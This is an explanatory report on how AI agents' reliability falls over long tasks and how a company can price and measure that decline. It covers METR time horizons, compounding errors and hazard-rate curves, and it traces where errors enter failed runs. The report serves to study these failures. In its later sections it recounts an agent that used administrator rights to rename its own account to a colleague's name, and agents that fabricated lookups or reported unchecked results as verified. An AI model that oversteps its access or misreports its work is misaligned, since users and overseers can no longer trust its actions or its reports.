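# Pricing the decay of reliability over long runs into the deployment of AI agents

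## What reliability decay is and why it has a price

Reliability decay is the decline in an AI agent's chance of doing its work correctly as the work gets longer or the agent stays in service longer. An agent that handles five-minute requests almost without fault may fail half the time on a job that would take a person a day. After an early mistake, the agent may also keep making faulty changes to files, records and accounts for hours before anybody looks. The company that deploys the agent bears the cost of failed attempts, inspection, damage and repairs. If it estimates these costs beforehand, it can use them to decide how long the agent may work alone, what the agent may touch and how much money to set aside for errors.

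### Agents and long runs

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, together with the software that runs it. The model (usually a large language model, which generates text) proposes an action, such as running a command or querying a database. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness; it also tracks state and schedules checks and recovery. Reliability depends on both the model and the harness, so two companies can build on the same model and see different failure rates because only one harness runs tests after every change.

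The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy, or how much an agent does without asking anyone, as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A company can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one run unattended on simple work. It therefore does not have to grant more autonomy whenever a better model comes out, and it can use the expected cost of failures to decide how much to grant.

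A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from first step to last. Unlike a single chatbot answer, which a user can read and discard, a run has later steps that depend on earlier ones. An agent that picks the wrong database column at the start will produce wrong totals even if its arithmetic is correct. The agent also stores state in notes, summaries and files, so a false belief can persist after the step that produced it. A run also affects systems the agent does not control, and Wang and colleagues point out that restoring the agent's state to an earlier point does not undo those effects.

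Task length here means the time a skilled human would need for the task, not the time the agent takes. For planning, a company needs a measure it can set before the run begins, and the number of steps, hours on the clock and changes to outside systems all depend on how the run goes. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long log may be a sign of trouble. The evaluation nonprofit METR also measures tasks in human time in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

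METR also counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem, can count as a task of many hours. If a company can split a job into pieces that really are independent, a failure in one leaves the others intact.

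### Three kinds of decay

People use "decay" for three different declines. A company that confuses them will measure the wrong thing, or will try to fix a fault in the agent's memory by buying a better model.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The usual summary of this decline is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed this measure, which METR estimates by fitting a curve to an agent's results on tasks with known human completion times. METR (2026) stresses that the horizon is not the time an agent can work independently, and that a company cannot delegate every task below it, since some tasks need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. It also puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software and research work.

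The slope also differs between kinds of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A company can therefore learn little about how an agent's success will decline on invoices from how it declines on code.

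A different decline occurs within a single run, when the agent's accuracy per step falls as the run goes on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them each turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, answering without intermediate reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its trials. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over those turns.

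To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so buyers of current reasoning models may see less of it. Where the effect occurs, it mostly adds errors after the first one. That makes a failed run more damaging and harder to clean up, but it doesn't make the first error more likely.

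Reliability engineers describe the risk of a first failure by the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of work given no failure so far. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) finds that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rate rises during a run. This conclusion is doubtful because Mittal also finds that agents rarely recover from an error, and an average that includes runs already gone wrong will fall even if the hazard rate stays constant. The study also used synthetic tasks and mostly small or older models, so its figures are a poor guide to how a current agent will perform.

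The slowest decline takes place over weeks of service, as models, memory and surroundings change. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated it by putting ten memory systems through 50 to 200 sessions of generated conversation and asking at intervals about facts from earlier sessions. They distinguish four causes:

- Compression: the agent loses details when it summarises its history.
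- Interference: similar entries pile up and crowd out the right one.
- Revision: a value changes and the agent goes on answering with the old one.
- Maintenance: operators change the system, for instance by replacing the model that writes the memory, and the agent loses facts that it had kept.

One simple design in the study kept the whole history and searched it for relevant passages. Between session 8 and session 50, its accuracy on facts still in storage fell by 37 percentage points, whether the agent used an old GPT model or a recent one. The search no longer returned the right passage, so a model that was better at reading could not help. The agents seldom said they did not know, and increasingly gave a well-formed answer that belonged to someone else. However, the test required a bare value, which discouraged them from abstaining.

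Stored knowledge can also become wrong because the world has changed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory drift" for stored knowledge gradually departing from the truth. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that reuse a procedure that worked before the environment or the goal changed. A success rate measured in March may therefore be wrong by June, even if nobody has changed the model.

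### How small errors compound

Longer tasks can fail more often even if no single step gets harder. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right. The chance that the agent gets all 100 right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance would be about 90%.

Sinha and colleagues write the general rule as *p*ᵗ, where *p* is the accuracy per step and *t* the number of steps. The success rate drops to a given level *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. It reaches one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so small gains in accuracy can be worth a great deal on long work.

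The 37% figure holds only if the steps are independent, accuracy is constant and the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents break all three conditions, which can move the success rate in either direction. An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and fixes the code will do better than 37%, while one whose accuracy slips late in the run will do worse. Errors also tend to cluster because, as Khanal and colleagues put it, a confused agent tends to stay confused. If average accuracy stays at 99%, clustering leaves more runs with no errors and puts more errors in each of the remaining runs.

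The same reasoning works with human time in place of steps, which removes the need to define a step. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that a constant hazard rate for each minute the task would take a human roughly matched METR's early results. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks will complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks have many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

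The rule can be badly wrong when used to forecast how one agent will do on one kind of work. In Mittal's study, the decline followed the compounding pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But on a test in which agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, one model succeeded in 87% of trials at eight steps and 13% at sixteen, where the rule predicts 76% (87% squared).

### Where decay costs money

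Decay costs a company money through repeated attempts, review, damage before discovery, and recovery.

A failed run uses up computing and time, and whether a retry is likely to succeed depends on why the run failed. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the horizon of the GPT-5 agent that METR tested, the agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the agent's overall success rate is 50%, but its chance of succeeding on a second try after a failure is only about 17%, because most of the tasks that fail once are tasks it cannot do. Anyone who budgets for the same 50% chance on every retry will set aside far too little.

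Review costs money on every run because nobody knows beforehand which runs are good. Zhu and colleagues observed answers that were wrong but well-formed, which suggests that a reviewer cannot rely on error messages or gaps in the output and has to compare the work with what it should have been. That takes a skilled reviewer's time, and some failures will still get through.

The damage an agent's error does before anyone notices depends less on the model than on what the company lets the agent access and how long it lets the agent run unchecked. An error that can waste an afternoon when the agent only drafts changes for approval can produce thousands of wrong records in the same time when the agent has write access to live systems.

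To recover from an error once somebody finds it, staff first have to establish what the agent did. Wang and colleagues observe that agent frameworks often keep no record of which actions have already affected outside systems. If better models fail less often, the cost of recovery will not necessarily fall in proportion. METR expects that an agent needing half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complex ways, and that each failure would take more labour to resolve.

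### A billing migration as the running example

A hypothetical software company wants to move its billing service to a new system and may use an agent to do it. All the inputs below are assumed for illustration, and no company has reported them.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Task length | 8 hours |
| Cost of a skilled human | $150 an hour, or $1,200 for the task |
| Agent's 50% time horizon on the company's own work | 10 hours |
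| Computing | $17.60 per human-hour of task length |
| Final review by a person | 20% of task length |
| What the agent does | Edits code, changes production records, emails customers |

One run costs $140.80 in computing. Final review takes 1.6 hours, or $240 at the same hourly rate. If every run succeeded and errors had no further consequences, the migration would cost $380.80, less than a third of what it would cost to have a human do it. But the task is nearly as long as the agent's 50% horizon, so failure will be common, and the actual cost depends on the consequences of each failure.

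The 10-hour horizon is the least trustworthy input. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and well specified, while a billing migration depends on old code, contracts and the habits of particular customers. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmarks imply. A company in this position would have to measure the horizon on its own past tasks.

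What the agent is allowed to change matters as much as how often it fails. Engineers can return code to an earlier version. Production records are harder to restore, because customers keep paying and changing their plans while the wrong values are in place, and restoring a backup would erase the records of that activity too. If the agent emails a customer the wrong amount, the company can only send a correction.

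## Measuring how success falls with task length

The 10-hour horizon in the billing example is a guess until the company tests the agent on its own work. Testing produces a success curve, which shows the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is one point on that curve. A company with an 8-hour job needs the success rate near 8 hours, while a company that wants to leave thousands of short jobs unattended needs the rate for short tasks, where failures are rare and hard to count.

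### Choosing, running and scoring the tasks

Finished tasks make good test material because the company already knows how long they took and what a correct result looks like. They should be the kind of work the agent will do, and they should range from much shorter to much longer than the job in question.

METR's procedure is a usable template, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes it step by step. METR assembled 228 software tasks and recruited engineers for timed attempts, typically about four per task. It used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task length, or an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without valid timings. The agent then attempted each task several times without help, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

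Task length depends on whose time the company records. Naam notes that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. If the company times its own billing engineers, who know the old system, it will record shorter task lengths and so find a shorter horizon for the same agent. The company can still use that horizon if it times later tasks the same way, but it can't compare it directly with METR's published horizons.

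Scoring has to be strict, because a success rate is useful only if the company could use the result of every run counted as a success. For the billing migration, a run would succeed only if every customer's next invoice matched the contract, the old records survived and no customer received an email by mistake. Partial credit hides such failures. On the longest tasks in the study by Khanal and colleagues, agents earned 59% of the available credit on average but fully completed only 53% of the tasks.

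A run that hits a time or spending limit also counts as a failure if the same limit will apply in service. Interruptions from outside need more care. In a trial run, Khanal and colleagues used free accounts for three of their models, and these accounts reached their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones. This inflated the models' apparent success rates by up to 15%. Running the tasks in random order would have spread the interruptions evenly across short and long tasks.

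General model rankings are a poor substitute for a test of this kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the actual work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Repeated runs and intervals

Repeated runs on the same task tend to end the same way, so running the agent many times on a few tasks gives less information than running it on more tasks, though each task takes effort to prepare. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that the share would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length.

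The GPT-5 results near that agent's horizon show how much less information repeated runs give than runs on new tasks. If a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, the correlation between two runs on the same task is two thirds. Five runs on one task then reveal about as much about the average success rate as 1.4 runs on different tasks. With a budget of 100 runs, a company would learn far more from running 100 tasks once than from running 20 tasks five times, which would be equivalent to only about 27 independent runs. Repeating some tasks is still worthwhile because it distinguishes tasks the agent sometimes fails by chance from tasks it cannot do at all.

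After the runs, the company fits a curve and estimates its uncertainty, usually with the bootstrap. It draws a new random sample from the tested tasks, allowing repeats, fits the curve again, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the 95% confidence interval. The company should sample whole families of related tasks, because tasks that share a codebase or a customer tend to succeed or fail together. METR's 228 tasks fall into only 79 families.

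A curve should also predict success on tasks that weren't used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to four fifths of the task families and tested them on the rest. On 11 of 12 measures, curves that shared one slope across agents predicted better than METR's original method, which gives each agent its own slope. A company that compares several agents on a small sample should probably use a shared slope too.

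### Three curves through the same points

The literature uses three formulas for the success rate *S* at task length *t*. In each of them, *H* is the 50% horizon.

- Exponential: S(t) = 2^(−t/H). The hazard rate is constant.
- Weibull: S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k). The shape *k* controls the hazard rate, which falls with length if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. With *k* equal to 1 the curve is the exponential.
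- Log-logistic: S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b). METR fits this curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length. The slope *b* sets how sharply success drops around the horizon.

The table applies them to the billing example's assumed horizon of 10 hours. The values are illustrative calculations, not measurements. The Weibull shape of 0.6 comes from the analyses below. A log-logistic slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to what METR has found.

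| | Exponential | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Success at 8 hours | 57% | 55% | 56% |
| Success at 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 99% horizon | 9 min | 31 s | 6 min |

All three curves put the chance of success on the 8-hour migration between 55% and 57%, but they differ much more for short jobs. At one hour, the Weibull curve implies more than twice as many failures as the exponential, and its 99% horizon is about one-seventeenth as long. A company therefore can't use the 50% horizon alone to decide which jobs an agent can do without supervision.

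All three formulas also assume that success declines smoothly with task length, which may not be true. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, they found that tasks hardly got harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Length may predict very little in some kinds of work. They cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. Before fitting a formula, a company should plot its raw success rates by task length to see whether they fall at all.

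### From a constant hazard rate to a falling one

Ord argued for the exponential partly because it is simpler, with one parameter where the other curves have two. Under it, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* he checked the first ratio against METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data.

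A constant hazard rate fitted the results for people less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their hazard rate had been constant, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and was 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but their shape parameters were no lower. The hazard rate thus seemed to fall with task length for models, and to fall faster for humans.

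In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that these results changed his mind because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the exponential is a special case of the Weibull and a Weibull curve can therefore always fit at least as well. He concluded that his earlier rule was too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

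The human figure needs caution because it pools people of different ability, which makes a curve decline more slowly, as Ord pointed out in 2025. The fitted shape also can't be right for very short tasks. With a shape of 0.37 and a 10-hour horizon, a person's 99% horizon would be about 0.4 seconds.

The choice between the Weibull and log-logistic curves remains open. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven of the models, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. But according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Few companies could run that many before a new model replaced the one they were testing.

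### Why a falling hazard rate may not mean safer runs

METR's records give the human time for each task and whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. These analyses therefore estimate the hazard rate by comparing success on shorter tasks with success on longer ones. A mix of easy and hard tasks can make this estimate fall even if the actual rate stays constant during each run. Hamilton takes the falling rate as a sign that agents get better as they go on, but that cannot be shown from these data.

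Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. For each hour of human work, the agent has a 1% chance of failing on an easy task and a 20% chance on a hard one, and neither rate changes. Averaged over both kinds, success is 90% at one hour and 51% at ten. If the average hazard rate were constant, success at 20 hours would be the square of 51%, or 26%. It is actually 41%, because almost all the agent's successes at that length are on easy tasks.

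The average hazard rate in this example drops from 10.5% in the first hour to 3% in the eleventh, even though no individual run becomes safer. A Weibull curve through the success rates at one and ten hours would have a shape parameter of 0.79, well within Hamilton's range for leading models.

The same explanation could account for METR's log-logistic curve. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, and those rates follow an exponential distribution, the average success rate is exactly a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. Ord raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a footnote to his 2025 paper, before Hamilton's analysis. The unanimous sets of runs in METR's data support this possibility, since they suggest that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty for a given agent.

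Agents may also become more reliable during a run. To find out, a company would need to log when each error occurs over many runs on tasks of similar difficulty. Until then, it should not treat a falling hazard rate in a pooled curve as a reason to relax its checks late in a run, since a run on a hard task may be as risky in its last hour as in its first. It should also fit separate curves to different kinds of work wherever it has enough tasks.

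### Human time and agent steps

The study by Khanal and colleagues shows that a single curve of success against task length can hide a lot. They wrote 33 tasks for each combination of four length bands and three kinds of work: software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten models attempted each task three times with a plain harness and three times with one that added a notepad, giving 23,392 completed runs. With the plain harness, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 53% on longer tasks.

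Most of the decline came from software, where performance dropped steeply. Web research declined less, with the average score, including partial credit, falling from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing barely changed. The researchers attribute these differences to human time being a poor guide to what an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. For some work, a company may therefore get a better curve by plotting success against expected tool calls.

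Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than compounding predicts, but their figures don't support this when task length is measured in human time. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. They assumed that tasks in the third band were four times as long, so they predicted 33% success in that band, and they observed 22%. But the shortest tasks take at most five minutes and those in the third band take at least thirty, so the factor should be six or more. With a factor of six, the prediction is 19%, slightly below the observed 22%.

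As a second piece of evidence, they cite that agents failed before completing even the first part of a task more often when the task was longer. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that failed this way rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The researchers attribute the rise to early errors that persist. However, an agent that never completes the first part has had little time to accumulate errors, so it is at least as likely that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

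Part of the decline in success on longer tasks may come from the test's rules. The researchers stopped runs that used too many steps, read more than 120,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) or repeated the same action, and long tasks are more likely to hit these limits. The more robust finding is that a ranking on short tasks may not hold on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air scored 95% on the shortest tasks and 67% on the longest, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 94% and 83%.

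Mittal measured length in dependent steps instead of the time a person would need. The synthetic tasks were keeping account balances, tracking a changing variable, editing a string of characters and following a hidden chain of links. A simulator checked every answer exactly. Nine models produced 10,664 runs. They ranged from a model with 1.2 billion parameters to older commercial systems such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. This design controls the number of steps well, and it let Mittal show that success declined more steeply when the agent's context was shortened.

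Some of the figures are imprecise. Every success rate on the hidden-chain task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that Mittal ran 15 trials for each. If so, the 87% at eight steps has a 95% interval from 62% to 96%. One small model did better at sixteen steps (33%) than at four (7%), which is hard to fit with any smooth curve.

The fall in accuracy within long runs and the headline projection are both averages over all models and tasks. Mittal reports a mean accuracy of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 0.42 on tasks of eight steps. But if a typical agent had an accuracy of 0.61 at each step, its success rate on those tasks would be only 0.61^8, or about 0.02.

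Averaging over models with very different accuracy can explain the gap. The study has 36 combinations of model and task. Suppose 9 of them get 99.95% of steps right, 5 get 97%, 6 get 88% and 16 get 18%. The mean accuracy is then 0.61, and the average success rate is 0.42 after eight steps and 0.24 after a hundred, matching the first and last values in Mittal's projection. This example shows that the figures can be consistent, but not that Mittal averaged this way. If Mittal did, the 0.42 combines near-perfect agents with ones that almost always fail, so it is not a sound basis for predicting how a particular company's agent will do.

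### Why long horizons are uncertain

METR's 50% horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. According to Naam, the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about 4 hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of two working days may therefore fail one in five tasks that take half a working day.

METR warned in May that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, mainly because too few of them were long. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. An older version of the suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, by the count in *How to game the METR plot*, so one or two extra successes could move the horizon considerably.

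As agents improve, they succeed on nearly every task in the suite, leaving too few failures to locate the task length at which success drops to one half. The results then show that the horizon is long, but not how long. METR said in a January 2026 note that its error bars had historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction and were getting wider. The researcher who wrote the note could not say whether one recent Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

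The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks to the suite. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that these would take people far longer than the original ones. The longer tasks give strong agents more room to fail, but they also make the result depend on estimated lengths. Nguyen and Fithian caution that there is no prior reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with length on new, longer tasks as it does on the existing ones.

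The update also included work that calls for judgment, where length may matter less than the kind of task. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. A billing migration requires similar judgments, such as deciding what an ambiguous old contract entitles a customer to.

Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work inside AI companies is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and tool failures. He calculates that extrapolating METR's trend to current models would give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length, since a specialist can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Correcting for a full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three to four times.

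An error of this size would matter far more to the billing company than its choice of curve. If the true horizon were 2.5 hours, a quarter of the company's 10-hour figure, the chance of completing the 8-hour migration would fall from about 56% to between 11% and 25%, depending on the curve.

### How many runs a first measurement needs

A rough estimate of the horizon does not take many tasks. Suppose the billing company picks 60 past tasks, 12 each at 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 8 hours and 16 hours, and runs the agent once on each. If the true curve is log-logistic with a slope of 1 and a 10-hour horizon, the 95% interval will be about 5 to 20 hours for the horizon and about 39% to 71% for the success rate on 8-hour tasks. Both intervals would be wider if the results on related tasks were dependent.

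That may be precise enough to rule out an agent but not to set a narrow budget. The company would need about 96 independent tasks of a single length to estimate the success rate at that length to within 10 percentage points, and about 384 to estimate it to within 5.

The 60 tasks represent 351 hours of human work. At the example's rates, the test would cost about $6,200 in computing and, if scoring takes as long as final review, $10,500 in staff time. An agent that never failed would save $819 on one migration, so the test would need at least 21 such migrations to pay for itself through savings alone. A company with a single migration might do better to assume a low success rate and plan for failure.

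Showing that failures are rare takes many more runs. If an agent fails 1% of the time, its chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure is 0.99^n. This drops below 5% at 299 runs, so a company needs 299 successful runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one run fails, it needs 473 runs in total. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs almost 3,000 runs without a failure.

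The runs have to be on different tasks, since 300 successes on the same task show only that the agent can do that task. A good agent can also miss the target by chance, since one that fails once in a thousand runs on average has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300.

Testing the billing agent to this standard on 8-hour tasks would be pointless, because it would probably fail within the first few. The test is affordable on short tasks, since three hundred 9-minute tasks add up to 45 hours of human work, or $792 in computing. The results would also help to choose between the curves. With a 10-hour horizon, the company should expect about 3 failures under the exponential, 4 under the log-logistic and 16 under the Weibull with a shape of 0.6. That difference is large enough to distinguish the Weibull, which has a much shorter 99% horizon, but not to tell the other two apart.

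## Finding where errors enter a long run and why they persist

A success rate shows how often an agent fails but not where a company should put its checks. Two agents may each fail half of all 8-hour tasks, one because it misunderstands the brief at the start and the other because it damages records near the end. Somebody has to read the logs of failed runs to tell these two problems apart. The step that caused a failure often comes well before the first step that looks wrong.

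### The agent that renamed an account

Wang and colleagues retell a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company chat. It used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

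Only two of the agent's 98 actions, changing the account name and sending a message to the wrong recipient, affected anything outside the agent. A test of the final result would have shown that no server was running, but not why. A rule against editing user accounts would have stopped the first error, and checking the message's recipient against the brief would have exposed the second. A limit on idle turns would have ended the run much sooner. Restarting the agent from an earlier saved state would not have restored the account name.

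### What 95 failed runs contained

The same researchers, at Villanova University, studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents share a task. Most of the runs (88) came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. Claude, an AI model, read each log in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against that error, any response to it, and the checks that could have caught it.

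In the Who&When runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup the agent never performed, and 11% were observations an agent misread or dropped. The rest came from tools, faulty briefs, the environment and handoffs between agents.

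In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents ignored it in 88% of those runs. No agent mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem did not help much either. In 29 runs an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief. Restoring the agent's own state to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

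The annotating model judged that an independent reviewer, reading the evidence the agents had ignored, could have caught the error in 74% of runs. Requirements written and fixed before the run began could have caught it in 67%, checking the agents' beliefs against the actual state of files and systems in 43%, limits on stalled runs in 40%, and a rule that every stored fact needs a source in 38%. The model made these judgments in hindsight, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place.

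Some failures had a cause outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs that used one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, human annotators blamed an agent that had not made the rejected request. A company that records only agent errors could likewise try to improve an agent when it should fix the software.

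The study has several limits:

- A language model did the annotation, and no person has yet checked a sample. Its choice of step was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the Who&When runs.
- The runs come from research systems that answer questions and write code in isolated environments. In 92 of them, no action touched a shared system, so the study can't show how errors spread through live billing records.
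- The study covers only failures, so it can't show whether successful runs contain as much contrary evidence.
- The 18% figure is weak evidence about very long runs. The model looked for the earliest error, which favours early steps, and 59 of the 88 runs came from a system whose typical run had nine steps. In a run that short, 18% is the second step.

### How early a check could catch the error

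*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined longer runs and included successful ones. It analysed 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. The agents used seven models, mostly from 2025, and three harnesses. A model drafted the labels for the failed runs, and two people reviewed each one.

The median failed run had 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of it at about step 16. At around step 12, the run reached a point after which the agent never recovered. Half of the failed runs reached that point within one step of the error, but a fifth took more than ten steps. If the billing migration followed the same proportions, the deciding error would come about 2 hours into the 8 hours of work, and the first visible sign almost 3 hours later.

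Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Signs of error appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), so finding one in a log does not mean that the run will fail. However, agents reacted to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers counted only reactions before the point of no recovery, which gave agents in failed runs less time to react.

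To test whether a reviewer could detect failure during a run, they also showed another model the opening parts of 600 runs, half of which failed, and asked whether each was already past the point of no recovery. The model was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it caught only 18% of the runs that were past that point. When it was given the task's requirements, it caught 29%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery.

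These results are far below the 74% that the Villanova annotator credited to an independent reviewer, but that figure is a judgment made with the whole log, while these results come from tests on partial logs. A company that plans to use a model as a live reviewer should expect performance closer to these lower results until it has tested the reviewer on its own runs.

### Four ways an error persists

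A false belief persists because later steps treat it as true. In 74 of the 95 Villanova runs, agents kept wrong information and reused it. In one run described by Zhao and colleagues, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, but the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. Unverified assumptions like this one caused 31% of the deciding errors, more than any other cause.

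An agent's written notes can strengthen a false belief. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified" changes the meaning of a fact without recording the change. They propose storing the source, the time of observation and the remaining uncertainty with each fact, so that a later change to the fact also invalidates any conclusion drawn from it. If a billing agent notes that amounts are in dollars, the note should name the table the agent looked at, so that the agent or a reviewer can check the table again before the agent writes to customer records.

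Agents also fail to follow instructions or to pass them on correctly. In 15% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, the deciding error was ignoring or forgetting an explicit requirement. In ten Villanova runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task before the work began, and the team answered the wrong question.

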